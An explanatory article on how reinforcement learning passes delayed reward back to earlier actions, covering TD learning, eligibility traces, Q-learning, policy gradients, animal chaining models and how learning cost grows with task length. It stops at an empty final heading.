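# Passing reward backward in reinforcement learning, and how much complex behaviour it can explain

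## What does it mean to pass reward backward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, but nobody shows it the right action. Training adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Engineers have trained agents this way to play board games and video games, control robots and steer balloons through the stratosphere. Many of the field's ideas came from the psychology of animal learning, and neuroscientists have since used its mathematics to study the brain.

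Reward often arrives long after the actions that earned it. A learning method has to connect the two, so that winning a game at move sixty changes how the agent plays move twelve in future games. Passing reward backward means using a later reward to change the value or likelihood of earlier actions and of the cues that prompted them. Researchers disagree about how much complex behaviour this can produce by itself, partly because they mix up different questions.

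### A key, some apples and a door

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, trained agents on Key-to-Door, a small video-game task with three phases. The agent starts in a room with a key, which gives no reward when taken. It then spends a long stretch collecting apples, which give immediate reward. Finally, it reaches a door that it can open only if it took the key, and there is a reward behind the door. In the version in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021), opening the door is worth 5 points.

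The agent's *state* is the situation it is in, such as facing the door with the key in hand. In each state it chooses an *action*. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing, which usually gives each action a probability. A complete run, from the first room to the end, is an *episode*.

Training aims at the *return*, the sum of all the rewards from a given moment until the episode ends. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a *discount factor*, a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, applied once for every step of delay. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the discounted return from that step is

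Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

with the sum running to the last step of the episode. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value. Hung and colleagues use 1/(1 − γ), which here is also 100 steps, as a rough measure of how far ahead such an agent can learn to look. Several of their tasks put 30 seconds of apple collecting in the middle, at 15 steps a second, which makes 450 steps. Over that distance a door reward of 5 points shrinks to about 0.05, while a 5-point apple ten steps away still counts for 4.5.

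Setting γ to 1 would count the door's reward in full, but the return would also include every apple. The number of apples differs between episodes, so the return would vary for reasons unrelated to the key. The agent gets the apples whether or not it fetches the key, so they don't draw it away, but the noise they add makes the key's contribution harder to learn. Hung and colleagues found that fairly simple agents with no discounting did learn to fetch the key when the apple reward varied little, and did worse as it varied more. Discounting removes much of this noise by ignoring the far future, but that means ignoring the door's reward too.

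The last basic term is the *value function*, a learned estimate of the return to expect. The value of a state, v(s), is the expected return from state s under the agent's policy. The value of an action, q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Rewards come from the environment, but the agent must estimate values from experience. Suppose an agent always opens the door when it can. Ignoring discounting, leaving the first room with the key is worth 5 points more than leaving without it. Once the value function contains that difference, the agent can learn to take the key using only what happens in the first room. Update rules produce this difference in the value function, many of them by adjusting each estimate towards a slightly later one.

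### The credit assignment problem

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, posed the general problem in 1961 and called it the credit assignment problem, as it is still known. His examples were playing chess or checkers and writing a computer program. At the end of a game, it is clear whether the machine has won. But each success "is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" (Minsky, quoted in Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*), and the problem is how the machine should divide the credit among them.

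Minsky considered dividing credit equally, so that if a million decisions went into a win, each would get a millionth of the credit. This rewards a blunder as much as the move that rescued the game, and Minsky thought it would work only where the decisions were more or less independent of one another, in machines that were correspondingly weak at solving problems. He already thought reward needed help on harder tasks, where he wanted to define success locally, at the level of subgoals, and to use a graded series of problems to prepare the machine for the difficult ones.

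Pignatelli and colleagues collect half a dozen later paraphrases of Minsky's question and find that researchers agree on the informal idea but much less on the mathematics. They define credit assignment as estimating the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. Formally, they start with a function K(c, a, g) that takes a context c (usually the current state), an action a and a goal g, and returns a measure of how much the action influences the goal. The credit assignment problem is to learn, from recorded experience, a function that matches K for every context, action and goal.

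Pignatelli and colleagues leave open which measure K should be, but the choice matters. In one of their examples, the agent's first action alone decides whether it ends up with a reward of 1 or 0. If it chooses well, every later action has a value, q, of 1 and is optimal, although none of them contributed to the reward. Subtracting the value of the state from the value of the action gives the *advantage*, which is zero for those later actions and so looks more like credit. A properly causal measure would hold up even better when circumstances change, but they note that it is much harder to learn from experience. Action values are comparatively easy to learn because this only requires recording which actions go together with which returns.

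### The chain task

Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, studied how much an animal can learn from reward, beginning with a simpler task that makes calculation possible. The task is a row of states numbered from 0 to l, and the animal starts at state 0. In every state it can choose among m behaviours. One is correct and moves it to the next state, and any other sends it back to state 0. Only state l gives a reward, b, and every other state carries a small penalty, c, for time and energy. After reaching state l, the animal returns to state 0 and can try again.

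With 10 behaviours to choose from (m = 10) and a sequence of four (l = 4), there are 10,000 possible sequences, one of which leads straight to the reward. The number of attempts an untutored learner needs grows as steeply as the number of sequences. In Enquist and colleagues' model, value spreads back from the rewarded state one state at a time through *conditioned reinforcement*, in which a neutral cue that precedes reward becomes rewarding itself. They call the model *chaining*, after the psychologist B. F. Skinner's account of how single behaviours link into sequences.

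The chain task and Key-to-Door are hard for different reasons. In the chain task, any error sends the animal back to the start, so the last l actions before a reward must all have been correct, and there is little doubt about which of them deserve credit. The hard part is reaching state l for the first time, because no method can pass a reward backward until the animal has received one. This is a problem of *exploration*, which means trying actions not yet known to lead to reward. In Key-to-Door, an agent that wanders about will sometimes pick up the key and open the door by accident. The hard part there is detecting that picking up the key contributed to the reward. A long task can easily have both problems.

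### Three claims that sound alike

Enquist and colleagues make three claims of very different strength about chaining. The first is that chaining can learn sequences of any length. The second is that it cannot do so in a reasonable time "unless favourable circumstances intervene". The third is that, with the support of genetic predispositions, it may be enough to explain how most non-human animals, if not all, come to behave as efficiently as they do. Remembering only one of these claims gives a misleading picture of the others, so it helps to name each kind.

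The *in-principle claim* is that passing reward backward would find the best behaviour if the learner had unlimited experience. No experiment can run forever, so the evidence has to be mathematical. Enquist and colleagues show that the average update in their model moves the value of a state towards the reward at the next state plus the value of that next state. True values must equal this sum, a relation known as the Bellman equation, which underlies the standard methods for computing optimal behaviour. They use this to argue that the learned values end up close to the true ones, provided that the learner changes its estimates in small steps, keeps trying alternatives while favouring the better ones, and can tell the states apart.

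To refute the in-principle claim, a critic would need a task that meets those conditions and still leaves the learner stuck with worse behaviour. A task that breaks one of the conditions shows only a limit of the claim. For example, suppose the apple room looks the same with or without the key, the agent has no memory, and its learning method passes value only from each situation to the one just before it. The apple room then has the same value whether or not the agent has the key, so that value can't indicate that taking the key was worthwhile, however much more experience the agent gets.

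The *feasibility claim* is that passing reward backward finds complex behaviour within an amount of experience that a learner can have. For an animal, the limit is a lifetime, and usually much less because it has to find food while it learns. For an AI system, the limit is what the developer can pay for. The claim means little until someone states the limit. The best evidence is a curve showing how the number of attempts rises as the task gets longer, either calculated, as in the chain task, or measured by training agents on longer and longer versions. The evidence should also include a full list of whatever else went into the training, because a single impressive success may depend heavily on something on that list.

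A single failure needs the same caution, because it may be specific to one method. The standard agents that Hung and colleagues tested on Key-to-Door did not learn to pick up the key reliably. Another agent did, on the same task with the same rewards. When it recalled a stored memory, it sent value directly back to the time when the memory was formed. So the standard agents' failure is evidence against one way of passing reward backward, but not against the general idea.

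The *origin claim* is that animals, people or AI systems actually acquired their behaviour through reward passed backward. A proof or a learning curve is not enough to establish this, because a behaviour that could have been learned this way may have arisen differently. An animal, for example, may have inherited or copied it. For an AI system, the evidence would be its training record and repeat runs that each leave out one ingredient. With animals, researchers can watch the young acquire a skill, change which of its steps lead to reward, or look in the brain for the signals that the mechanism requires.

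Mistakes are especially useful for testing the origin claim. Enquist and colleagues point out that there is typically only one way to be optimal, so optimal behaviour equally supports every theory that predicts it. Because an animal can go wrong in many ways, a particular error is stronger evidence for a theory that predicts it.

The origin claim may also hold for only some kinds of learner. Enquist and colleagues limit their claim to non-human animals. Hung and colleagues expect a full explanation of how people connect distant causes and effects to involve nearly all of human cognition, including planning, logical reasoning and language. These positions are compatible, though they can seem to conflict when quoted side by side.

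### What counts as added structure

The "favourable circumstances" in the chain task are examples of *added structure*, which is anything besides reward and its backward passage that helps a learner. It can be innate tendencies, demonstrations by someone who already has the skill, earlier training on other material, a model of how the world responds to actions, a division of the task into larger units, or a series of stages from easy to hard.

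Enquist and colleagues give the example of a squirrel learning to open hazelnuts. It cannot open them at birth, but it inherits a tendency to try only a few behaviours on them, such as rotating, biting and prying. Halving the number of behaviours an animal tries cuts the number of possible four-step sequences to a sixteenth. The environment also helps, without requiring any prior knowledge. The squirrel sometimes finds a nut with a cracked shell, which lets it practise the final step that leads directly to the food.

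It is not entirely clear where passing reward backward ends and added structure begins. Random exploration is part of the basic mechanism, since a learner that never explores has nothing to learn from, but a built-in tendency to try promising actions first is added structure. Rewards for intermediate steps are harder to classify. The learner treats them like any other reward, but somebody had to know the route well enough to place them. An animal trainer who at first rewards one correct step, then only two in a row, then only three, has divided the task into stages, and it makes sense to count that as added structure even though the animal learns every stage through reward. Natural selection can also supply intermediate rewards. In the model of Enquist and colleagues, genes determine which states are rewarding in themselves, and if one of those states lies halfway along a useful sequence,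 part of the problem is already solved when the animal is born.

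## How does reward reach earlier actions and cues?

Suppose an agent passes through the same four states, in the same order, in every episode, and receives a reward of 1 when it leaves the last one. It makes no choices, so it can learn only how much return to expect from each state. This example is enough to show how most methods of passing reward backward work. The simplest is *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, which corrects the value of a state as soon as the agent takes one more step.

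### One step at a time

The TD update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, V(s) is its current estimate of that state's value, r is the reward it received on leaving, s′ is the state it has reached, and γ is the discount factor, as before. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V(s). The sum r + γV(s′) is a second estimate of the same return, made one step later, when the agent knows one more reward. The difference in the brackets, called the *TD error*, is positive when the step went better than expected and negative when it went worse. The *learning rate* α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of this difference the update removes.

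Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let every value start at zero. In the first episode, the values of the first three states don't change, because the agent receives no reward on leaving them and each next state is worth zero. When the agent leaves the fourth state, it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. There is no next state's value to add, so the fourth state's value becomes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In the second episode, the agent moves from the third state to the fourth, which is now worth 0.5, so the third state's value rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The table shows the values over four episodes.

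| After episode | First state | Second state | Third state | Fourth state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| True value | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Value moves back by one state per episode, and only a little of it arrives at first. The first state initially gains 0.046, a sixteenth of its true value, and its estimate takes 12 episodes to come within 10% of that value. The third state learned from the fourth state's estimate, which was only half the correct value at the time. Training one estimate on another is called *bootstrapping*.

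Part of the delay comes from the order of the updates. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, pointed out that a learner could store the whole sequence and update the states in reverse order. In the four-state example, the fourth state would gain 0.5, the third would gain 0.225 from that increase, and the second and first would gain 0.101 and 0.046, all after a single episode. But the learner would have to remember the episode and wait until it was over, whereas the ordinary update needs only the latest step.

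### Letting one reward update many states

An *eligibility trace* gets value to the early states sooner without storing the episode. The agent keeps a number for each state, called its trace, which rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and then shrinks by a factor of γλ at every step, where λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1. At each step the agent computes the TD error as usual, but corrects the value of every state in proportion to its trace, not just the value of the state it has left.

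With λ = 1, which gives full traces, each trace shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step in the example. When the reward arrives, the four traces, from last state to first, are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The TD error is 1, so a single episode gives the states values of 0.5, 0.45, 0.405 and 0.365. The first state's estimate now takes 4 episodes to come within 10% of its true value. With λ = 0.8, the first episode gives values of 0.5, 0.36, 0.259 and 0.187. With λ = 0, only the latest state has a trace, so the update is the same as the one-step rule. Sutton named this family of methods TD(λ). He noted that traces could fade in other ways, but this way lets the learner compute each new trace from the previous one.

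Another option is to count several real rewards before turning to an estimate. The *n-step return* adds up the next n rewards, discounted, and then adds the discounted value of the state the agent has reached. For n = 2 this is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(s″)

where r₁ and r₂ are the next two rewards and s″ is the state two steps on. In the four-state example, the two-step version gives value to the last two states in the first episode and to the first two in the second, so value reaches the start in half the time. If n is large enough to reach the end of the episode, no estimate is left in the sum. This is the *Monte Carlo return*, the discounted total that the agent actually received.

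Monte Carlo returns give the four states the same values as full traces do. Sutton illustrated the reason with a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose Monday's forecast is 50 per cent, Tuesday's is 75 per cent, and on Saturday it rains. Monday's forecast was 50 points too low, which is also the sum of the changes from each day to the next, including 25 points between Monday and Tuesday. A learner can therefore correct Monday's forecast a bit at a time as the week goes on, and by Saturday it will have made the same total correction as one that waited for the outcome. Sutton proved this for predictions that are weighted sums of the available measurements. If sequences can be up to M steps long, he estimated that the step-by-step version often needs only 1/M of the memory and computing speed.

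### Why learn from an estimate at all?

Sutton used a board game to show why an estimate can be a better learning target than the real outcome, even when that outcome is on its way. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90 per cent of the time. One day the player reaches a new position, moves from there into the bad one, and wins anyway. A learner that goes by outcomes has seen the new position only once, followed by a win, so it moves that position's value towards 1. A TD learner moves it towards 0.1, the value of the bad position. The TD learner is closer to the truth, because the new position led to one that usually loses and the win came from whatever happened afterwards.

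The example also shows the weakness of each method. If the player goes from the new position to the bad one many times, the Monte Carlo target will be 1 in about a tenth of the games and 0 in the rest. These targets correctly average 0.1, but they scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. This scatter is called *variance*. The TD target would be 0.1 every time. However, if the player wrongly believed that the bad position won 30 per cent of games, the TD target would be too high by 0.2 every time, until that belief improved. Error that averaging doesn't remove is called *bias*. Monte Carlo returns have no bias, but they vary with chance events at every later step. One-step TD targets are affected by chance in only one step, but they include all the error in the next estimate. Raising n or λ reduces the bias and raises the variance, and the best setting depends on how noisy the task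 is and how good the estimates already are.

Sutton tested the trade-off on a random walk. Five states lie in a row between two exits. Each walk starts in the middle and moves left or right with equal probability until it leaves, and the learner has to predict the chance of leaving on the right from each state. The true chances, from left to right, are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and tried seven settings of λ. When the learner went over each set repeatedly until its predictions settled, λ = 0 gave the smallest error and λ = 1 the largest. When it went over each set only once, λ = 1 was still the worst, but the best setting was near 0.3, partly because λ = 0 is slow to carry value back along a sequence.

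The first of these results surprised people who knew that the λ = 1 rule, with repeated training, fits the outcomes in the training set as closely as possible. With only ten walks, those outcomes depend heavily on chance, and a close fit reproduces the chance variation. Sutton proved that the λ = 0 rule converges to different predictions, the ones a statistician would calculate by first estimating from the data how often each state leads to each other state. This makes better use of each walk, because what the learner finds out about one state also improves the predictions for the states that lead to it. Sutton had no proof that TD learns faster in general, and a walk with five states is a very easy prediction problem.

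He also described a case where bootstrapping gives the wrong value. Suppose the bad position usually loses, but always wins when the player reaches it from the new position. The TD learner still gives the new position a low value, while the outcome-based learner values it correctly. The apple room in Key-to-Door is such a case for an agent without memory.

### From predictions to actions

The value of a state doesn't tell an agent what to do there, unless it also knows where each action leads. *Q-learning* avoids this by learning a value for every action in every state. Christopher Watkins introduced it in his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). The update is

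Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in the next state. Value still moves back one step at a time, but it comes from the best action that the agent knows of in the next state, even if the agent goes on to do something else. Singh and colleagues call such methods off-policy and note that, at least in concept, they can separate exploration from control. An agent can behave almost at random and still learn what it would earn by behaving well.

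Q-learning has the low variance and the bias of one-step TD. It also tends to overestimate values, because it updates toward the highest estimate among the next actions, which tends to belong to an action the agent has overrated. If two actions are both worth 0 and the current estimates are 0.2 and −0.2, Q-learning uses 0.2, and the update passes that error back to earlier states.

*Policy gradient* methods can do without values altogether. The agent has a policy with adjustable numbers θ (in a neural network, the connection weights), and after an episode it changes them so that each action it took becomes more or less likely, depending on the return that followed:

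θ ← θ + αRₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Here π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action taken at step t, Rₜ is the return from that step on, and ∇ log π is the direction of change in θ that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. Suppose an agent in the chain task has a separate preference for each of ten behaviours in each state, all equally likely at first, and completes the whole sequence by luck. If we ignore discounting and penalties, the return from every step is 1. In a common version of the policy, with α = 0.5, the preference for the behaviour used in each state rises by 0.45, and the preference for each of the other nine in that state falls by 0.05. A single success produces these changes in every state of the sequence, without passing value from state to state.

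On average these changes point in the right direction, so the method is unbiased. Its variance is high because each action gets credit for all the reward that follows, including reward it did not affect. In Key-to-Door, the policy gradient strengthens whatever the agent did in the first room whenever it later collects many apples. A standard remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, such as the average return, from each episode's return, so that only better-than-usual episodes strengthen actions. This reduces the variance and adds no bias as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. One popular method for training language models computes the baseline from the scores of other answers to the same question. In his introduction to a 1992 collection of reinforcement learning papers, Sutton credited Ronald Williams with a gradient theory for immediate reward. The update above extends the idea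 to delayed reward by using the return.

*Actor-critic* methods combine the two approaches. The critic is a value function trained by TD learning. The actor is a policy trained with the policy gradient, but with the critic's TD error in place of the return. If an action leads to a state that the critic values more highly than expected, the action becomes more likely immediately, perhaps long before any reward. This greatly reduces the variance, because the actor's updates no longer depend on chance events across the whole episode. However, errors in the critic's values also distort the actor's updates. Until the critic has learned the value of the key, its TD error can't reinforce fetching it. Engineers often adjust the balance between variance and reliance on the critic by using n-step returns or traces for the critic or the actor. A newer group of methods starts from an outcome and estimates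 which earlier actions made it more likely.

### How a cue becomes rewarding

The chaining model of Enquist and colleagues has a critic too, although they built it by adding conditioned reinforcement to a standard theory of animal learning. It consists of two learning equations and a rule for choosing behaviour. The first equation changes the value v of choosing behaviour B in state S:

Δv(S→B) = αᵥ[u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

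The second changes the conditioned value w of the state itself:

Δw(S) = α_w[u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

S′ is the next state, and αᵥ and α_w are learning rates. The primary value u is the value a state has for the animal from birth, as the taste of food does. The conditioned value w is the value a state has gained because of what tends to follow it.

The second equation is the TD update in different notation, with u(S′) as the reward and w(S′) as the value of the next state. It has no discount factor, but delay still lowers a state's value because each neutral state on the way to the reward carries the small penalty c. Without w(S′), the first equation would be the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a classic model of conditioning from 1972. An animal following that rule can learn the last step of the chain task, which leads directly to the reward. But at every earlier step, the correct behaviour leads only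 to another neutral state, so the animal learns to value it at −c, no better than a mistake.

Enquist and colleagues give the example of a dog that hears a click before it gets food. Suppose the food is worth 1, both learning rates are 0.5, and the small penalties are left out. At first the click is worth nothing. After one pairing with food its conditioned value is 0.5, after two it is 0.75, and after three it is 0.875. Now the dog happens to sit, and the trainer clicks. The value of sitting rises by 0.5 × 0.875, or about 0.44, at the moment of the click. The dog hasn't eaten yet, and the update would be the same if no food came, so the click itself has acted as a reward for sitting. The place where the dog sat gains conditioned value in the same way and can then reinforce whatever brought the dog there. If the trainer stops giving food after the click, then by the second equation the click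 loses half its value each time it isn't followed by food.

The animal chooses each behaviour with probability proportional to e^(βv), where v is the behaviour's value and β sets how strongly the animal favours higher-valued behaviours. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at a very high β it almost always chooses the one it values most. With β = 2, the dog is now about 2.4 times as likely to sit as to do any one thing it values at zero.

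Q-learning passes back the value of the best known action, whereas chaining passes back a state's conditioned value, which reflects what the animal usually gets from there, mistakes included. A cue that leads to a state where the animal usually makes mistakes therefore remains a weak reward, even after the animal has begun to learn the right response. Enquist and colleagues acknowledge that their equations were not new. Wiering had published them in 2005 as a machine learning algorithm, but few people in that field went on to use it.

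### From checkers to Q-learning

The earliest known program to learn this way was Arthur Samuel's checkers player of 1959. It scored positions with a weighted sum of features, and it changed the weights to move each position's score closer to one calculated by looking some moves ahead. Unlike today's methods, it never tied the score of a final position to whether the program had won. Samuel saw that a function giving every position the same score would therefore have satisfied the learning rule. To discourage this, he included a fixed term for how many more pieces the program had than its opponent. The program improved a great deal overall, but it sometimes got worse during long stretches of play against itself. Samuel found that setting its largest weight to zero got it improving again. He thought the program had been stuck in a dead end and that this change got it out. Sutton suggested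 instead that the scores had become consistent from move to move while having little to do with winning.

John Holland's *bucket brigade*, described in 1986, passes credit between rules instead of positions. Rules bid for the chance to act, and their bids depend on their strength. A winning rule passes the strength it bid to the rules that triggered it, and gets it back if it triggers others in turn. Only rules that achieve something in the outside world receive new strength from it. Over many runs, that strength travels back along the chain, much as value does in the four-state example. The main difference, as Sutton saw it, is that the bucket brigade credits the rules that caused the next rule to act, while TD learning credits whatever came just before.

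Sutton and Andrew Barto had meanwhile used temporal differences to model classical conditioning, the kind of learning in which Pavlov's dogs came to expect food. Barto, Sutton and Watkins (1990) treated that model as a method for solving engineering problems. Neuroscientists later compared the model's error term with the activity of dopamine neurons. Sutton's 1988 paper separated the method from the larger systems that had used it and presented it as a general way of learning to predict. It also contained the first proof that a TD method converges. If the process is sure to end, the learning rates are small enough and each state is suitably described, the average predictions of the λ = 0 rule approach the true ones.

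Sutton distinguished TD learning from *backpropagation*, the standard way of training neural networks, which also sends errors backward. Backpropagation carries an error back through the layers of a network to find which weights contributed to it, while TD learning carries it back through time. The two work well together, and by 1987 Charles Anderson had combined them to balance a broomstick and solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle.

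### Dynamic programming and the proof for Q-learning

Watkins's thesis presented reinforcement learning as a step-by-step form of *dynamic programming*, a family of methods for calculating the best behaviour when the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states are already known. Dynamic programming starts with arbitrary values and sweeps through all the states, replacing each value with the average reward for the next step plus the discounted average value of the states that could follow. As Pignatelli and colleagues explain, every sweep brings the values closer to the true ones. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 it takes at most 22 sweeps to reduce that error to a tenth. The method then changes the policy to pick the action with the highest value in each state, and repeats the process until neither the values nor the policy improve.

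TD learning makes the same correction without knowing the probabilities. It uses the one next state that the agent reached, and a small learning rate averages the corrections over many visits. Q-learning also works without a model, and it improves the policy as well, because the maximum in its update assumes that the agent will choose the best action next. Barto, Sutton and Watkins had connected the two fields in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* by noting that tasks with delayed consequences fit the framework of dynamic programming if an accurate model is available.

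Watkins's thesis only sketched a proof that Q-learning works, and Watkins and Dayan (1992) gave the full proof in *Q-Learning*. They showed that, under a few conditions, the learned values converge with probability 1 to those of the best possible behaviour. The rewards must have upper and lower limits. The learner must keep a separate entry in a finite table for every action in every state, and must keep trying each of those actions indefinitely. The next state and reward may be random, but their probabilities must depend only on the current state and action.

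The remaining condition is that, for each entry in the table, the learning rates used over all its updates must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both requirements. The infinite sum lets an estimate move as far as it needs to, however wrong it was at the start. The finite sum of squares means the steps eventually become small enough for random noise to average out. The constant rate of 0.5 in the four-state example fails the second requirement, but this did no harm because nothing in that example was random.

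Watkins and Dayan conceded that requiring the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often may seem a strong condition, but argued that no method could guarantee finding the best policy under a weaker one when outcomes are random. The steps don't have to be consecutive, so the learner could use records of separate moments in any order. They proved the main result for discounted rewards and sketched an extension to undiscounted tasks that are sure to end.

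Modern systems most obviously break the proof's requirement of a finite table. A neural network shares its weights among all states, so an update to one value changes many others, and researchers have built small examples in which Q-learning's estimates then grow without limit. Such networks often learn well in practice, but the proof doesn't explain why.

Even where all the conditions hold, the proof supports only the in-principle claim. It doesn't support the feasibility claim because it doesn't estimate how many trials the learner needs. The theorem assumes endless attempts, which include endless successes, so it leaves out the difficulty of reaching the reward for the first time in the chain task. Like any proof, it also leaves the origin claim open.

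## How does the cost of learning grow with the length of a behaviour?

Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning finds the best behaviour given unlimited experience. A learner with limited experience has to find the reward at least once, pass its value back to the start of the behaviour, and keep small errors in its estimates from building up along the way. Difficulty with any of these can make a long behaviour unlearnable in practice, and solving one problem may not help with the others.

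### Finding the reward and carrying it back

*Social learning through associative processes* (Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2019) gives m^l as the average number of attempts before a random learner first reaches the reward in a task like the chain task, where m is the number of options per step and l is the length of the sequence. With ten options and a sequence of three, that is 1,000 attempts, if each attempt starts at state 0 and ends when the learner makes an error or reaches the reward. If r different sequences lead to a reward, the average falls to m^l/r (Lind and Jon-And, 2025, *Sequences and animal intelligence*).

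The first success is only the beginning for a learner that uses one-step updates. Suppose that one good experience fixes a link for ever. After the first reward, the learner knows what to do in state 2, and state 2 has become valuable, but it still chooses at random in states 0 and 1. It needs about 100 more attempts to get back to state 2, which fixes the right choice in state 1. Another 10 or so fix the choice in state 0. The total is

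m^l + m^(l−1) + … + m = 1,000 + 100 + 10 = 1,110 attempts.

With ten options at each of three steps, finding the reward takes 90 per cent of the attempts. However long the sequence is, carrying the value back takes at most about a ninth as many attempts as finding the reward. Full eligibility traces, which would let a single success update all three links, would save only 110 attempts. They save a larger share when there are fewer options. With two options and ten steps, finding the reward takes about 1,024 attempts and carrying its value back takes another 1,022.

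Suppose a trainer now starts the learner in state 2, next to the reward. The learner finds the correct choice in about 10 attempts. The trainer then starts it in state 1, where the correct choice leads to a state that already has value, and finally in state 0. The learner needs about m × l = 30 attempts in all.

| Expected attempts with ten options per step | Three steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
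| Random search, until the first reward | 1,000 | 10 billion |
| One-step updates from the start, whole sequence | 1,110 | 11.1 billion |
| Start moved back from the reward, whole sequence | 30 | 100 |

At one attempt per second, 11.1 billion attempts would take about 350 years, and 100 would take less than two minutes.

These figures assume that one experience is enough to learn a link, but real learners usually need more. Enquist and colleagues allow for this with a number a, the trials needed to learn a rewarded action, which multiplies their estimates but leaves the ratio between them unchanged. The figures also assume that only one sequence works, that the learner recognises every state, and that it never strays from a link it has learned. A learner that still explores on 1 per cent of its steps would complete a fully learned 100-step sequence without straying only 37 per cent of the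 time.

An easier source of reward can make a long sequence even harder to learn. Enquist and colleagues imagine a young predator that can hunt small prey with a single behaviour or large prey with a long sequence. At first, the predator gets rewards far more often from small prey, so it hunts them more and more and practises the long sequence less.

The growth is exponential partly because any error in the chain task sends the learner back to the start. If an error left the learner where it was, it would take about 10 steps to get out of each state, and about 100 to reach the reward at the end of a ten-step chain. It would then need about 90 steps to reach the last state before the reward again, then 80 to reach the one before that, and so on. Enquist and colleagues give the total as ml(l + 1)/2, which here is 550 steps. They also found that if the learner starts each attempt in a random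 state, the number of steps needed to learn the chain grows only with the square of its length, even when errors send the learner back to the beginning.

### When exploration is not random

The chain task is one of a family of problems called *combination locks*, which usually have two actions per state. Ian Osband and colleagues designed a similar task, DeepSea, to test exploration. The agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid, drops one row at every step, and chooses whether to move left or right. The only worthwhile reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must move right every time to reach it. Each move to the right also carries a tiny penalty, so an agent that hasn't found the reward learns to avoid the only route to it. In a grid with 20 rows, an agent that moves at random finds the reward about once in a million episodes.

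Both tasks are much easier for a learner that explores systematically. In the chain task with ten options and ten steps, suppose the learner remembers what it has tried in each state and where each action led. It tries the options in state 0 until one leads to state 1, then repeats that action and works through the options in state 1, and so on. It makes at most nine errors in each of the ten states, so it solves the task in at most 91 attempts without a trainer. Enquist and colleagues' claim that any learner can initially find the reward only by chance holds for a learner that chooses at random, but not for one that treats a new state as worth reaching.

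R-MAX is a standard algorithm of this kind. It treats anything it has not tried enough as leading to the highest possible reward, so it plans a route there and tries it. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) gives a limit on the number of steps R-MAX needs in *deterministic* problems, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. The limit is about S × A × T steps, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps per episode. For the ten-step chain, that is about 1,000 steps.

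Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, there is some deterministic problem it cannot solve in fewer than about T(A^T/2 − 1) steps. With ten actions and ten steps, that is about 50 billion. This does not contradict the earlier result, because problems of the same length can have very different numbers of states. The chain has only one new state per step, so a learner can explore all of it quickly. In the worst problems, nearly every sequence of actions leads to its own state, so S is about as large as A^T, and exploring every state means trying almost every sequence.

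In problems small enough for a table of values, a long horizon alone adds little to the difficulty of learning. Zhang, Ji and Du (2021), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, gave an algorithm for problems with random outcomes in which the total reward per episode is at most 1. The reward it loses while learning grows with the number of states and actions, but grows with episode length at most as a power of the logarithm. This result measures learning in episodes, and longer episodes still take longer to run. It also helps only if the number of states is manageable.

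Theoretical results are much less encouraging when there are too many states for a table, as in chess, and the learner has to approximate their values with a formula. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) describes problems in which a weighted sum of known features comes very close to the true value everywhere, yet a learner may still need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the horizon. The formula's small errors are enough to hide a single rewarding path in a branching tree. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2021) shows that even when the weighted sum is exact and the learner can query a simulator, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the number of features or the horizon,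 whichever is smaller. This worst case uses a very large number of actions.

Neither result conflicts with that of Zhang, Ji and Du, who allow the amount of experience needed to grow with the number of states. Du and colleagues, and Weisz and colleagues, show that a good formula for the values is not enough by itself to make that number irrelevant. All these lower bounds concern the hardest problem of a given type, and a real task may be far easier.

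### How errors build up

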